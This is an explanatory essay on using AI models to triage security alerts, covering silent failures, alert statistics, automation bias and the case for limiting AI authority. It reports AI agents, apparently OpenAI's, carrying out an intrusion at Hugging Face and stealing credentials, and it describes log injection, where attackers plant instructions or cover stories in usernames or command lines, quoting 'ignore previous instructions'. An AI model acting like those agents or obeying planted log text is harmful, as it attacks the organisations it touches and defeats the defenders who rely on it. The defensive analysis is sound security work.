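# Trust in AI Alert Triage and How It Can Fail Silently

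## How security alerts are triaged and what a silent failure is

Alert triage is the process of deciding which computer security warnings to investigate. This is usually done by a security operations centre (SOC), an in-house or hired team that watches an organisation's systems for intrusions and responds to them. Its detection software raises alerts all day, and someone has to close each one as harmless or escalate it for a closer look. Most alerts are harmless and the checking is repetitive, so SOCs have started to give parts of the job to AI, usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots.

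Few organisations publish their alert volumes. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts that the SOC of a supercomputing centre in Illinois collected between 2018 and 2022. The centre's monitoring raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them related to successful attacks. The SOC had nine members, so even the quietest days brought more than 2,600 alerts per person, although from 2020 a router handled some automatically by blocking the sender.

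A silent failure is a loss of detection that produces no alarm, error message or visible change for the worse. This is usually what happens when a team closes an alert about a real attack. The attacker carries on, but the queue gets shorter and the ticket shows a reason for closing. If the team instead escalates a harmless alert, an analyst loses some time but discovers the mistake. Silent failures happened long before AI. Yang and colleagues recall the data breach at the retailer Target, where security tools raised alerts in advance and the SOC did not act on them.

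### One alert, from event to closure

A real alert from a university security operations center (SOC) shows how an alert moves through triage. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes fourteen months of fieldwork there, during which two researchers worked shifts as analysts and built an AI assistant for the team.

A Windows computer on the network opened an encrypted connection to a public website that shows visitors their own internet address. Monitoring software recorded this event in a log. The log went to a SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs from many sources and runs detection rules over them. One rule matched the connection because a family of password-stealing malware uses such websites to report where its victim is. The match produced an alert, which became a ticket.

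This kind of rule cannot distinguish malware from a student looking up their own network address, so an analyst has to find the context. In most SOCs this is a tier-1 analyst, the first of usually three levels. At the university, the analyst checks the reputation of the outside address, searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it, looks up which device held that machine's network address at the time, and finds the device's owner in a register. Each lookup depends on the result of the previous one. Banstola and colleagues observed that analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small fraction of it making judgements.

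Their assistant did the lookups and drafted a report, but the draft for this ticket was wrong. The alert contained a link to a known malware sample, included as documentation for the rule. The draft described the sample as though it were on the computer, even while noting that no matching process had turned up there. The analyst closed the ticket as benign. The error did no harm because it pointed towards escalation and a person read the draft.

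A closed alert is one marked harmless that nobody is expected to look at again. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) notes that it may receive no further review at all. Closing an alert affects only that alert. Teams that tire of a noisy rule can also narrow the rule, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) points out that this change is permanent, so it suppresses future alerts as well.

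### Three jobs for AI, and who writes its input

Research on AI in security operations centers (SOCs) distinguishes detection, which generates alerts from raw logs, from screening, which sorts existing alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in a survey of 119 publications. Triage is part of screening, where AI can do three fairly different things.

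AI can score alerts to rank them in the queue, often without a language model. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) built a complete detection pipeline and ran it on a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. The pipeline gives each person, device or service a risk value between 0 and 1, which rises with every suspicious signal and halves every six hours. Scoring doesn't close any alerts, but analysts run out of time, so they may never read the ones at the bottom of the queue. Ndichu and colleagues measure this with the uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches any decision.

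AI can summarise dozens of log lines in a paragraph or a draft report, as the university's assistant did. An omission in the summary is harder to spot than a wrong label, because the analyst would have to open the logs to find it.

The triage model in Canale's pipeline receives an alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and some context about whose device is involved. It returns a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a list of the events it relied on. In the simplest version of the pipeline, a "benign" verdict with a confidence of 0.7 or more closes the alert without a human seeing it. At the university, the verdict was a draft that an analyst had to sign. People call both arrangements AI triage, but the model has far more authority in the first.

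Whatever the job, the model depends on the logs, and outsiders write part of them. When a browser requests a web page it sends a short description of itself, the user agent, which is free text that the sender can set to anything. The server records it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, list further fields of this sort:

- the web address requested and the data submitted with the request
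- the domain names that a machine looks up
- the headers of an email
- the username that someone types in a login attempt.

An attacker doesn't need an account to put text in the defender's records. A stranger can type a sentence into the username box, and the failed login will be recorded with that sentence in it. Someone who has already broken in controls more. Canale's simulated attackers could choose the file path of their own program, its command line, and the justification on an access request. By contrast, the time of an event and the name of the server that recorded it normally come from the defender's own machines.

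Log injection means placing text in such a field to influence the AI that later reads the log. It is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker manipulates a model through the data it processes instead of messaging it directly. The text may be a command or a cover story, which is false but plausible context that makes an attack look like routine work.

### What counts as an error

A false positive is an alert with no attack behind it. A false negative is a real attack that the system misses, but the term is used in two ways. The Australian government's guidance *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines it as the absence of an alert during a real incident. Writers on triage use it for an alert that fired for a real attack but that somebody then closed. Recall, the share of real attacks that a system finds, is ambiguous for the same reason, since it can be measured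 against all attacks or only those that reached triage.

"False positive" is also a loose term. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed SOC practitioners and found that most of what practitioners call false positives are benign triggers, where the rule correctly detected the activity but the organisation had a legitimate reason for it. The address-lookup alert was one example. At the supercomputing centre, Yang and colleagues found that benign triggers made up 49% of all alerts and failed attack attempts at least 27%. Benign triggers could limit any model's accuracy, because the fact that explains one may not be in a log. The university's assistant returned "uncertain" on fifteen alerts about one tunnelling service, which the analysts closed as benign because they knew that students on that campus set up such tunnels all the time.

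Sources differ on whether an alert about a failed attempt, such as an unsuccessful scan, counts as a real attack. The commercial SOC in *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) reports an incident only if at least one step of the attack succeeded. Tsegai and colleagues, who built a test set of 1,247 alerts, label anything that belongs to the attack campaign as attack-related, and 220 of their 225 attack alerts concern an attacker listing directories or scanning a website for weaknesses. Many of those probably wouldn't count as incidents at the commercial SOC. Recall figures based on different definitions can therefore differ a good deal even when neither tool is better.

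*Ruling the Unruly* also shows how a silent failure can get into the statistics. That SOC counts an alert as a true positive if its investigation led to an incident report. If an analyst wrongly closes an alert about a real attack, there is no report, so the SOC records the alert as a false positive. A model trained on those records would learn to repeat the mistake, and a test against the same records would score the model's wrong answer as correct.

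### An illustrative example with 10,000 alerts

In this invented example, a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 10 concern real attacks and 9,990 are harmless. One tool closes every alert. A second tool closes 99% of the harmless alerts and, by mistake, 3 of the 10 real ones.

| | Real alerts closed | Harmless alerts closed | Alerts left for analysts | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
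| Tool that closes everything | 10 of 10 | 9,990 of 9,990 | 0 | 99.9% | 0% |
| Selective tool | 3 of 10 | about 9,890 of 9,990 | about 107 | about 99.0% | 70% |

Accuracy is the share of alerts that a tool sorts correctly. Because most alerts are harmless, a tool that dismisses every alert can have higher accuracy than one that catches most real attacks but raises some false alarms. Studies of triage should therefore report recall, the share of alerts about real attacks that a tool flags.

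With the selective tool, analysts have far fewer alerts to read. They now open about 107, of which 7 are attacks. Although the tool lets through only one harmless alert in a hundred, about 93% of the alerts in the queue are still false alarms. When real attacks are rare enough, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms, which Ndichu and colleagues trace to Stefan Axelsson's work on the base-rate fallacy.

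The tool closed the other 9,893 or so alerts, and 3 of them were attacks, roughly one in 3,300. Someone who re-read 100 of the closed alerts at random would have about a 3% chance of finding at least one attack. The size of the analysts' queue would not reveal much either. If the tool had closed all ten real alerts, the analysts would have had about 100 alerts to read instead of 107, and people tend not to investigate a slightly quieter day. Real attacks can also be rarer than in this example. At the supercomputing centre's rate of 0.01%, only one of the 10,000 alerts would be relevant.

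### A wrongly closed alert and a lost case

The counts so far are of alerts, but a SOC wants to stop attacks, and one attack can raise many alerts. In November 2021 an intruder got into a server at the supercomputing centre through a misconfigured database. Yang and colleagues found that the intruder downloaded files, then used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords. The attack set off about 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of them for login attempts on other machines. If a tool had closed 1,000 of these in error, the team would still have had about 100 alerts that could have led them to the attack.

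Canale therefore counts attack cases, each of which is one attack with all its events, however many alerts it raises. A lost case is one that the detection rules caught but that has no alert left after triage. Suppose the ten real alerts came from four attacks, which raised five, three, one and one alerts. The selective tool wrongly closed three of the ten, so its recall per alert is 70% whichever three they were. If all three came from the attack with five alerts, every attack still has an alert left. If two of them came from the single-alert attacks, two of the four attacks are lost cases.

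The gap is large in Canale's measurements as well. One simulated two-day run contained 73 attack cases, and the detection stage caught 39 of them. A small Google model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, then triaged the alerts. It closed 31 of the 59 alerts that showed part of an attack, and lost 17 of the 39 detected cases. Recall was therefore 56% for the cases that reached triage (22 of 39) and 30% for all attacks (22 of 73). The 34 cases that detection missed are silent failures too, but no triage model could have caught them. Yang and colleagues found the same limit in real data, where network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks they examined.

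In another of Canale's set-ups, a larger model, Gemini 4, closed 109 alerts that showed attack events but lost no cases. That pipeline spreads the evidence of an attack across every linked account and device, so each attack had a spare alert. On three newly generated simulations, the same pipeline lost four cases. Spare alerts do offer protection, but they depend on the detection stage and on how noisy the attacker is, and an attack that triggers one rule once produces no spare alert.

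### When an alert is worth escalating

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) treats how sure a team should be before closing an alert as a matter of weighing the cost of a false alarm, C_FP, against the cost of a miss, C_FN. Let p be the probability that the alert concerns a real attack.

Escalating is a mistake only if the alert is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Closing is a mistake only if the attack is real, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Escalation is the better choice when

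p × C_FN ≥ (1 − p) × C_FP,

and solving for p gives the threshold:

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an alert should go to an analyst when its probability of being malicious is above 1/11, or about 0.091. An alert that is 90% likely to be harmless should therefore still go to an analyst, but a tool with a threshold of 0.5 would close it as "probably benign".

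The rule requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about one in ten of the alerts a model rates at 10% should turn out to be attacks. Chowdhury and Tanvir calibrate their classifiers' scores before they apply the threshold. A language model that attaches "confidence 0.9" to every answer does not give the formula a usable probability.

The ten-to-one cost ratio is also questionable. At that ratio, closing everything in the 10,000-alert example costs 100 units (ten misses at ten each), while the selective tool costs about 130 (100 false alarms plus three misses). Closing everything remains cheaper until a miss costs a little over 14 times as much as a false alarm. But ten is only an illustrative figure. Ndichu and colleagues cite an IBM estimate of $4.88 million for the average data breach. If a miss costs that much and a false alarm costs, say, $50 of an analyst's time, the threshold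 falls to about 0.00001, which is below the share of relevant alerts at the supercomputing centre. Applied literally, the formula would then have the team escalate every alert it knows nothing more about. Most missed alerts do not lead to an average breach, so the true ratio should be lower, but nobody knows by how much.

No team can escalate everything, but the formula evaluates each alert as if analysts had unlimited time. Canale instead starts with an alert budget, the number of false alarms analysts have time to read each day, which he sets at ten. He then compares systems by how many attacks they find within that budget.

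### Four routes to a silent failure

Four things can go wrong at triage without anyone hearing of it.

The model may misjudge the evidence, as when the AI agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested took an empty search result as a reason to close an alert. Its input may be missing or changed. The Australian guidance describes an organisation that collects logs from 10 of its 12 directory servers, so a search for activity on the other two would return nothing, whatever had happened there. An attacker may steer the model by putting a convincing false explanation in a username or command line. Or a reviewer may defer to the model when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. This is difficult to detect from the records because a signed draft looks the same whether or not the analyst checked it.

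## The case for letting AI close alerts

Supporters of AI triage point out that a SOC that gets more alerts than its analysts can read leaves some of them unread. In an article contributed to The Hacker News, Prophet Security, which sells AI triage, describes teams that had to "sample alerts rather than solving them". In ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, Brett Candon of Dropzone AI, a competitor, describes the problem of the past decade as "too many alerts, not enough humans". Even a fallible tool should be an improvement if it opens alerts that nobody was going to open.

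### How many alerts go unread

The most detailed figures come from a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners that the firm ViB ran for Prophet. In *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, Kohgadai (2026), Prophet's director of product marketing, reports that the average organisation leaves about 28% of its alerts uninvestigated. The median is 22%, so some badly overloaded teams pull the average up.

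Sixty percent of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated "later proved material", meaning that it risked exposing customer data, taking systems down or disrupting the business. IT-Online (2026) describes the finding more strongly, as an alert that "later became a material security incident", but an intrusion can put data at risk and still be stopped in time. The figure is high even under the weaker wording, and 34% said this had happened at least three times in twelve months. However, respondents were answering from memory and could only count alerts whose importance somebody eventually discovered.

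Other surveys give higher figures. ITPro reports Dropzone's finding that 55% of alerts are never investigated or validated and that only 2% of organisations fully investigate every alert, but gives no sample size. A survey by Crogl, another vendor, found that security operations centres (SOCs) investigate less than half of their alerts each day (TechSpective, *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day*, 2026). Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, writes that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated "in many organizations". The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published that paper, and the company TandemTrace sponsored it.

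The estimates run from 28% to 55%. A company paid for each of them, and at least three of the four companies sell a remedy. The surveys may also measure different things. If an analyst reads an alert's title and closes the alert within ten seconds, some respondents would call it uninvestigated even though the analyst looked at it. Many teams probably leave a substantial share of their alerts unread, but any specific figure is much less certain.

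### Why analysts cannot keep up

According to the SANS Institute's summary of Fuchs's paper, an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need 750 hours to give each one ten minutes, which is nearly 94 analysts working a full shift without breaks. Most SOCs are far smaller. Crowley (2025), in *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, found that the most common size is two to ten people and that 79% of SOCs operate around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so it takes more than four people to staff one position around the clock, and a team of ten has about two analysts on duty at any time.

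Those two could spend ten minutes on each of about 290 alerts a day. In Prophet's survey, though, the median investigation takes about 45 minutes, and the median organisation receives roughly 100 alerts a day. At that pace the ten-person team could investigate 64 of the 100, even if all ten did nothing but triage. This estimate combines medians from different surveys, and many alerts don't need 45 minutes, but it shows that a backlog can form even when analysts work hard.

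Alahmadi and colleagues heard the same from analysts in 2022, before vendors were selling them LLMs. One lead analyst said 99% of alerts were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". Another said of a badly written rule that "if it's just constantly firing, nobody's got the time to review all of them". A third had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alert for a database attack. The team couldn't switch the rule off because it might one day catch a real attack.

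Kohgadai reports that 40% of respondents had turned off a detection rule "or say they might" because they couldn't investigate the alerts it produced. The combined figure doesn't show how many had actually done so. He concedes that removing a rule that never leads to an escalation can be sound engineering. But if a team removes a useful rule for lack of staff, the attacks it would have caught raise no alert, so they aren't counted in the share of uninvestigated alerts. Ndichu and colleagues list similar ways of coping, such as blanket suppression rules and skimming the queue by severity. Supporters of AI triage can fairly say that teams already dismiss alerts in bulk, using cruder methods than a model that reads the evidence.

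Kokulu and colleagues found in 2019 that SOC staff didn't consider false positives a significant issue. Alahmadi and colleagues designed their study partly because of that finding.

### An alert that nobody saw

In September 2025 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published lessons from an intrusion at another federal agency. On 11 July 2024 attackers broke into a public-facing server through a flaw disclosed 11 days earlier. On 15 July the breached agency's endpoint detection software, which monitors individual computers for malicious activity, raised an alert for a tool called Stowaway on that server. The attackers were using Stowaway to relay their traffic into the internal network.

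Nobody at the agency noticed the alert. The attackers broke into a second server through the same flaw on 24 July, and they also reached a web server and a database server. The SOC found them on 31 July, when the software flagged a suspicious file on the database server. If someone had read the first alert, the response could have begun 16 days earlier.

Supporters have cases like this in mind, because the software detected the attack and no person had judged the alert, so an AI couldn't have overturned a correct human decision. But the agency may not have needed a language model. The software had already identified a known attack tool, so a simple rule to phone someone about such findings might have been enough. CISA's lesson was that the agency had not reviewed these alerts continuously. No triage could have helped on the web server, which had no endpoint protection.

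The breach at Target, where the SOC didn't act on the alarm, shows that holding automation back can also do harm. The detection tool could have deleted the malware by itself, but Target's security staff had disabled that function. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, SOCs commonly do this because false alarms have made them fear that an automatic action will disrupt the business.

### How well analysts judge the alerts they read

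Human analysts also make mistakes. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in the German-speaking countries on six cases from its own past alerts. The analysts had their usual tools, no AI, and half an hour for all six cases. Of their 72 verdicts, 60 (83%) were correct.

Two of the six cases were real attacks: a machine contacting an attacker's control server, and a malicious script on a computer. The analysts gave 19 correct answers out of 24 on these cases, a recall of about 79%. They called the attack a false alarm four times and left one answer blank. One of the weakest participants finished in 18 minutes, expressed high confidence and never looked at the addresses or domain names in the alerts. Experience didn't reliably improve reasoning, and a participant with more than ten years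 in IT gave some of the poorest explanations.

The analysts correctly explained only 22 of their 60 correct decisions. Moosmann and colleagues suspect that the analysts worked largely by intuition, or at least couldn't put their reasoning into words. This weakens a common objection to AI triage, that human analysts leave a reliable account of why they closed an alert.

The recall figure rests on 24 answers given under time pressure at one SOC, so it's a rough baseline. Security tools had already blocked both attacks, so some participants may have thought no problem remained. On the other hand, a third of the test cases were real, a share analysts rarely see at work. Yang (2024) counts 227 reports of true attacks at the Illinois supercomputing centre between 2002 and 2022, about eleven a year. An analyst there could close alerts for weeks without seeing a real attack, and people may well be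 worse at spotting something they almost never see.

### Handing over authority in stages

Few supporters want to hand the whole alert queue to AI on the first day. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* describes how the handover usually goes. Its author promotes Exaforce, which sells such a system, so this is a seller's account.

At first the AI investigates an alert, assembles the evidence and recommends an action, and an analyst approves or rejects it. The system records every step so someone can audit the reasoning later. The team tracks how the recommendations turn out for the kinds of alert that take up most of its time. Once the AI has built a record of accurate conclusions on one of those kinds, the team lets it act alone there, within limits the team has set. Analysts keep deciding on the other kinds until the AI has built a record on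 those too.

The article's example is Invisible Technologies, an Exaforce customer with a small security team. Exaforce's system flagged suspicious activity on one of the company's cloud accounts and traced it to the internet address of a shared employee workspace, which the team could quickly confirm. According to the article, Exaforce cut the average investigation time by 95% and saved the work of more than six full-time employees. The article gives no figures for attacks caught or missed.

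Using a track record this way has a weakness. Suppose one alert in 3,000 in some category is real. A tool that closed every alert without reading it would still have about a 72% chance of a perfect record over the first 1,000, because no attack had turned up yet. The tool's authority rests mostly on its agreement with analysts about harmless alerts, which accumulates quickly.

In the 2026 SANS survey of 444 security staff, 86 of whom the SANS Institute counted as SOC analysts, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that only 36% had made AI a defined part of the SOC's operations, while 43% used it without doing so. Crowley favours adopting AI, and worries less that it will perform badly than that "no one will know when it does".

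In Prophet's survey, 40% of respondents run AI in their SOC. Kohgadai reports that 57% still require a human to review every verdict before closure, which implies that many of the rest let some alerts close without human review. For actions beyond triage, 44% let the AI recommend actions but have a human carry them out, 30% let it carry out low-risk actions by itself, and none give it full autonomy.

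Those answers are about actions such as containing a threat, and closing an alert can easily fall outside limits on them. Candon describes Dropzone's agent as working in a "read-only, investigate-only mode", with no power to change anything in the customer's environment. That protects against the agent shutting down the wrong server, but if analysts read only what it escalates, they will miss any attack whose alert it wrongly closes.

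### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-known success for AI triage came in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder that uploaded a malicious dataset and used two flaws in the software that processes such uploads to run its own code. The intruder then stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. AI agents carried out the whole attack, in many thousands of actions. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose agents they were, but OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 concluded that they were probably OpenAI's.

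Hugging Face credits AI with the detection. Its monitoring uses an LLM to separate real signals from the daily noise, and correlating those signals flagged the compromise. The company then ran LLM agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the intruder had done and which credentials it had touched, which took hours instead of the usual days.

That second job nearly failed when the team first sent the logs to leading commercial models, which run on their providers' servers. The logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

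*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that during an incident "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". The episode suits him commercially because his business depends on open models, but the practical problem is real. Forlini also credits GLM-5.2 with detecting the attack, but the disclosure mentions it only for the later analysis and doesn't name the triage model.

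The refusals also matter for triage, though Hugging Face reports them only for the forensic work. Alerts about real attacks are the most likely to contain attack commands, so a filter could block the model on the alerts that matter most. A team that relies on a hosted model should check in advance that a refusal sends the alert to a person.

The Hugging Face case shows that LLM triage can help surface a fast, real attack on a working company, but it can't provide an error rate. Hugging Face doesn't report how many other alerts the system dismissed, or whether ordinary detection rules would also have caught the intruder. Disclosures like this one also leave out attacks that companies never detected.

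On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", after the intruder had spread over the weekend. One of its fixes was to ensure that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The fix suggests that a warning had been waiting for a responder, though Hugging Face doesn't say so.

### How good the tool would have to be

Whether AI triage is better than leaving alerts unread depends on what analysts do once they have the tool. Let s be the share of real-attack alerts in the unread pile, a the share that the tool escalates, and h the share that analysts recognise among those they read. Assume that analysts read everything the tool escalates.

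Without AI, the team finds h × (1 − s) of the real alerts. If the tool triages the whole queue, the team finds h × a. If analysts keep reading the alerts they read before and the tool triages only the rest, the team finds h × (1 − s) + h × a × s.

In the table, h is 79%, from Moosmann and colleagues, and a is 70%, the recall of the hypothetical selective tool in the 10,000-alert example.

| Arrangement | Real alerts found if s = 5% | If s = 28% | If s = 55% |
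|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75% | 57% | 36% |
| Tool triages the whole queue | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Tool takes only the unread alerts | 78% | 72% | 66% |

As long as analysts have time for the extra escalations, using the tool only on unread alerts is better than no AI in every column, and the same would be true of any tool that catches anything. This is the strongest form of the supporters' case, and I see no good numerical objection to it. But vendors usually want AI used on more than the unread alerts. Kohgadai advises teams to point AI at "the whole queue instead of a slice of it", which is better than no AI only if a is greater than 1 − s.

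None of the surveys measured what share of real alerts go unread. Teams tend to read the most severe alerts first, so the unread 28% of alerts probably contains well under 28% of the real ones. If it contains 5% of them, a tool that takes over the whole queue has to catch 95% of real alerts to break even.

Supporters would answer that analysts freed from the queue can look for attacks that raised no alert, which the formula leaves out. Kohgadai reports that 49% of teams that hunt for intruders at least weekly have found something their detection tools missed. That benefit could be large, but 8% of teams that never hunt also reported such a find in the same survey, so some respondents must have misread a question.

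The evidence on accuracy is thin. In its Hacker News article, Prophet says its accuracy is "consistently above 98%", including on real attacks, but doesn't describe a test. Among the AI users in its survey, only 30% said their tool's verdicts match an experienced analyst's at least 90% of the time, and 22% put the agreement between 50% and 69%. Ndichu and colleagues found that few of the 87 core studies they reviewed had tested AI screening in a working SOC. In Canale's simulations, one model lost 17 of the 39 attack cases that reached it and another lost none.

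The number of unread alerts is therefore proof that SOCs need help, but it doesn't measure whether a particular tool closes the right ones. A drop in that number could even mislead a team, because a tool that closed every alert on arrival would cut the uninvestigated share from 28% to zero in a day while marking every attack among them as benign.

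## The case for limiting what AI may decide

People who want limits on AI triage mostly accept a model that gathers evidence or drafts a report. They object to letting it decide that nobody needs to look at an alert. *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* (2025), a conceptual paper without experiments, treats partly automated evidence-gathering as safe but advises teams not to close alerts automatically "unless confidence is high".

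Three arguments support limiting what AI may decide. First, people supervise a machine poorly when it is usually right. Second, a language model cannot reliably separate its instructions from the text it reads, and attackers write some of that text. Third, a machine's authority should depend on how much harm its mistakes can do. Writers often treat these as one argument, but they call for different remedies, and a remedy for one problem can make another worse.

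### Supervising a machine that is usually right

The human-factors argument is much older than language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that automation makes operators worse at the two jobs engineers leave them, which are checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it doesn't.

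Taking over from automation requires skill, and skill fades without use. An operator who once ran a plant by hand but has since only watched it may perform like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They build that knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. Yet operators take over when something has gone wrong and they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned the work manually, and that their successors would never learn it.

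Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". An analyst who has to sign every AI verdict could likewise sign without thinking about what they are approving.

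Managers install an automatic system because it outperforms the operator, then ask the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because the operator can at best judge whether the decisions look acceptable.

An analyst can reopen a closed alert and repeat every lookup, whereas a plant keeps moving while its operator thinks. Checking triage decisions is therefore possible, but slow. In the 10,000-alert example, spending one minute on each alert that the selective tool closed would take about 165 hours, and the reviewer would read thousands of harmless alerts between one attack and the next.

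The loss of practice probably carries over more directly. The university's analysts could settle the tunnelling alerts because they knew their campus. Priyesh Bansal, who leads identity and security work at the AI company Cerebras, argues in an interview with SC Media (2026) that as AI takes over routine triage, analysts' skills "move up a level" towards judging what matters to the particular business. But if Bainbridge is right, people acquire that judgement by doing the routine work. Sasha Slankamenac of the consultancy Dariel told IT-Online that teams will still need experienced people to check the AI, but neither he nor Bansal explains how newcomers would gain that experience.

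Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. A SOC could similarly have analysts triage some alerts without seeing the AI's verdict. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but an AI that wrongly closes an alert fails silently.

Some of the studies in her paper favour automation. In one, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator, which suggests that automation helps most when the workload is high, as it is in a SOC with a backlog. In another study, though, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

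Parasuraman and Riley named these problems in a 1997 review. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglecting it, often because so many of its alarms are false. They traced many of those false alarms to designers who ignored how rare the dangerous condition was. Abuse is automating a function without regard for the people around it, which leaves them with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do.

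Their scheme can also count in favour of AI. Disuse already happens when security teams ignore noisy detection rules or, as at Target, switch off an automatic response. A triage model that removed most false alarms could give analysts a reason to take the remaining alerts seriously, but it could also lead them to trust its decisions to close alerts too much. Neither work studied security analysts, so experiments with analysts should count for more than either.

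### Reading text that an attacker wrote

The argument from security engineering would hold even if analysts never got bored. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), states it most clearly. It compares prompt injection, an attack on language models, with SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

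In SQL injection, a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. The furniture seller's "drop table" orders looked like such an attack. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database treats whatever the visitor types only as text.

David C argues that language models have no boundary between instructions and data. A model receives the developer's instructions and the outside text as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. Developers can make attacks harder by marking which part is data or training the model to prioritize instructions, but these measures don't create a boundary. Blocking suspicious phrases is even weaker, because an attacker can always find another wording.

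David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix this weakness in language models. He advises developers to use fixed safeguards outside the model to limit what it can do, and to consider whether a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should use a language model at all.

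One rule he recommends came out of a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In triage, a stranger who types a sentence into a username box has no right to close the alert about the failed login, so a model that has read the username shouldn't have that right either. The model could still summarise the alert or escalate it, since attackers rarely want attention, though some do. The attacks considered in *Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* include alert floods meant to exhaust analysts. Outsiders write part of so many logs that a team following the rule strictly could let a model close very few alerts.

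The comparison with SQL injection also doesn't cover cover stories, which deceive without giving instructions. Suppose an attacker's command line contains a false note that the program is part of a scheduled backup. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly could still believe the note, and so could an analyst. A person is better at resisting text such as "ignore previous instructions", which only a machine would obey, but a person or a model is more likely to catch a plausible lie by checking the backup schedule.

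The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, largely agrees with the NCSC. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners put prompt injection first in OWASP's list of risks for the third time running. OWASP advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to restrict what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. "Excessive agency", which includes giving a model more permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth place to third on the list.

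If OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. OWASP explains that teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be true, but the count could also be low because criminals seldom use the attack. In triage, it could also be low because a successful injection might leave nothing except one more closed alert. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls while an attacker is still refining an attack, but an attacker who only needs the verdict "benign" may not cause any.

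Government agencies have extended the warning to AI agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out actions. In May 2026, the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US issued joint guidance on these agents. The guidance, Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), notes that agents inherit the weaknesses of their underlying models, including prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, a shorter NCSC document adds a point closer to Bainbridge's, that problems can be harder to spot when an agent acts faster than people can review its actions.

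### Setting authority by consequence

The third argument assumes that any decision-maker will make mistakes and focuses on the harm each mistake would do. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a general framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. For SOCs, *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels between fully manual and fully autonomous work, with the level set by a task's complexity and risk. Bansal would weigh what an agent can do, what information it can see, and how widely it is connected.

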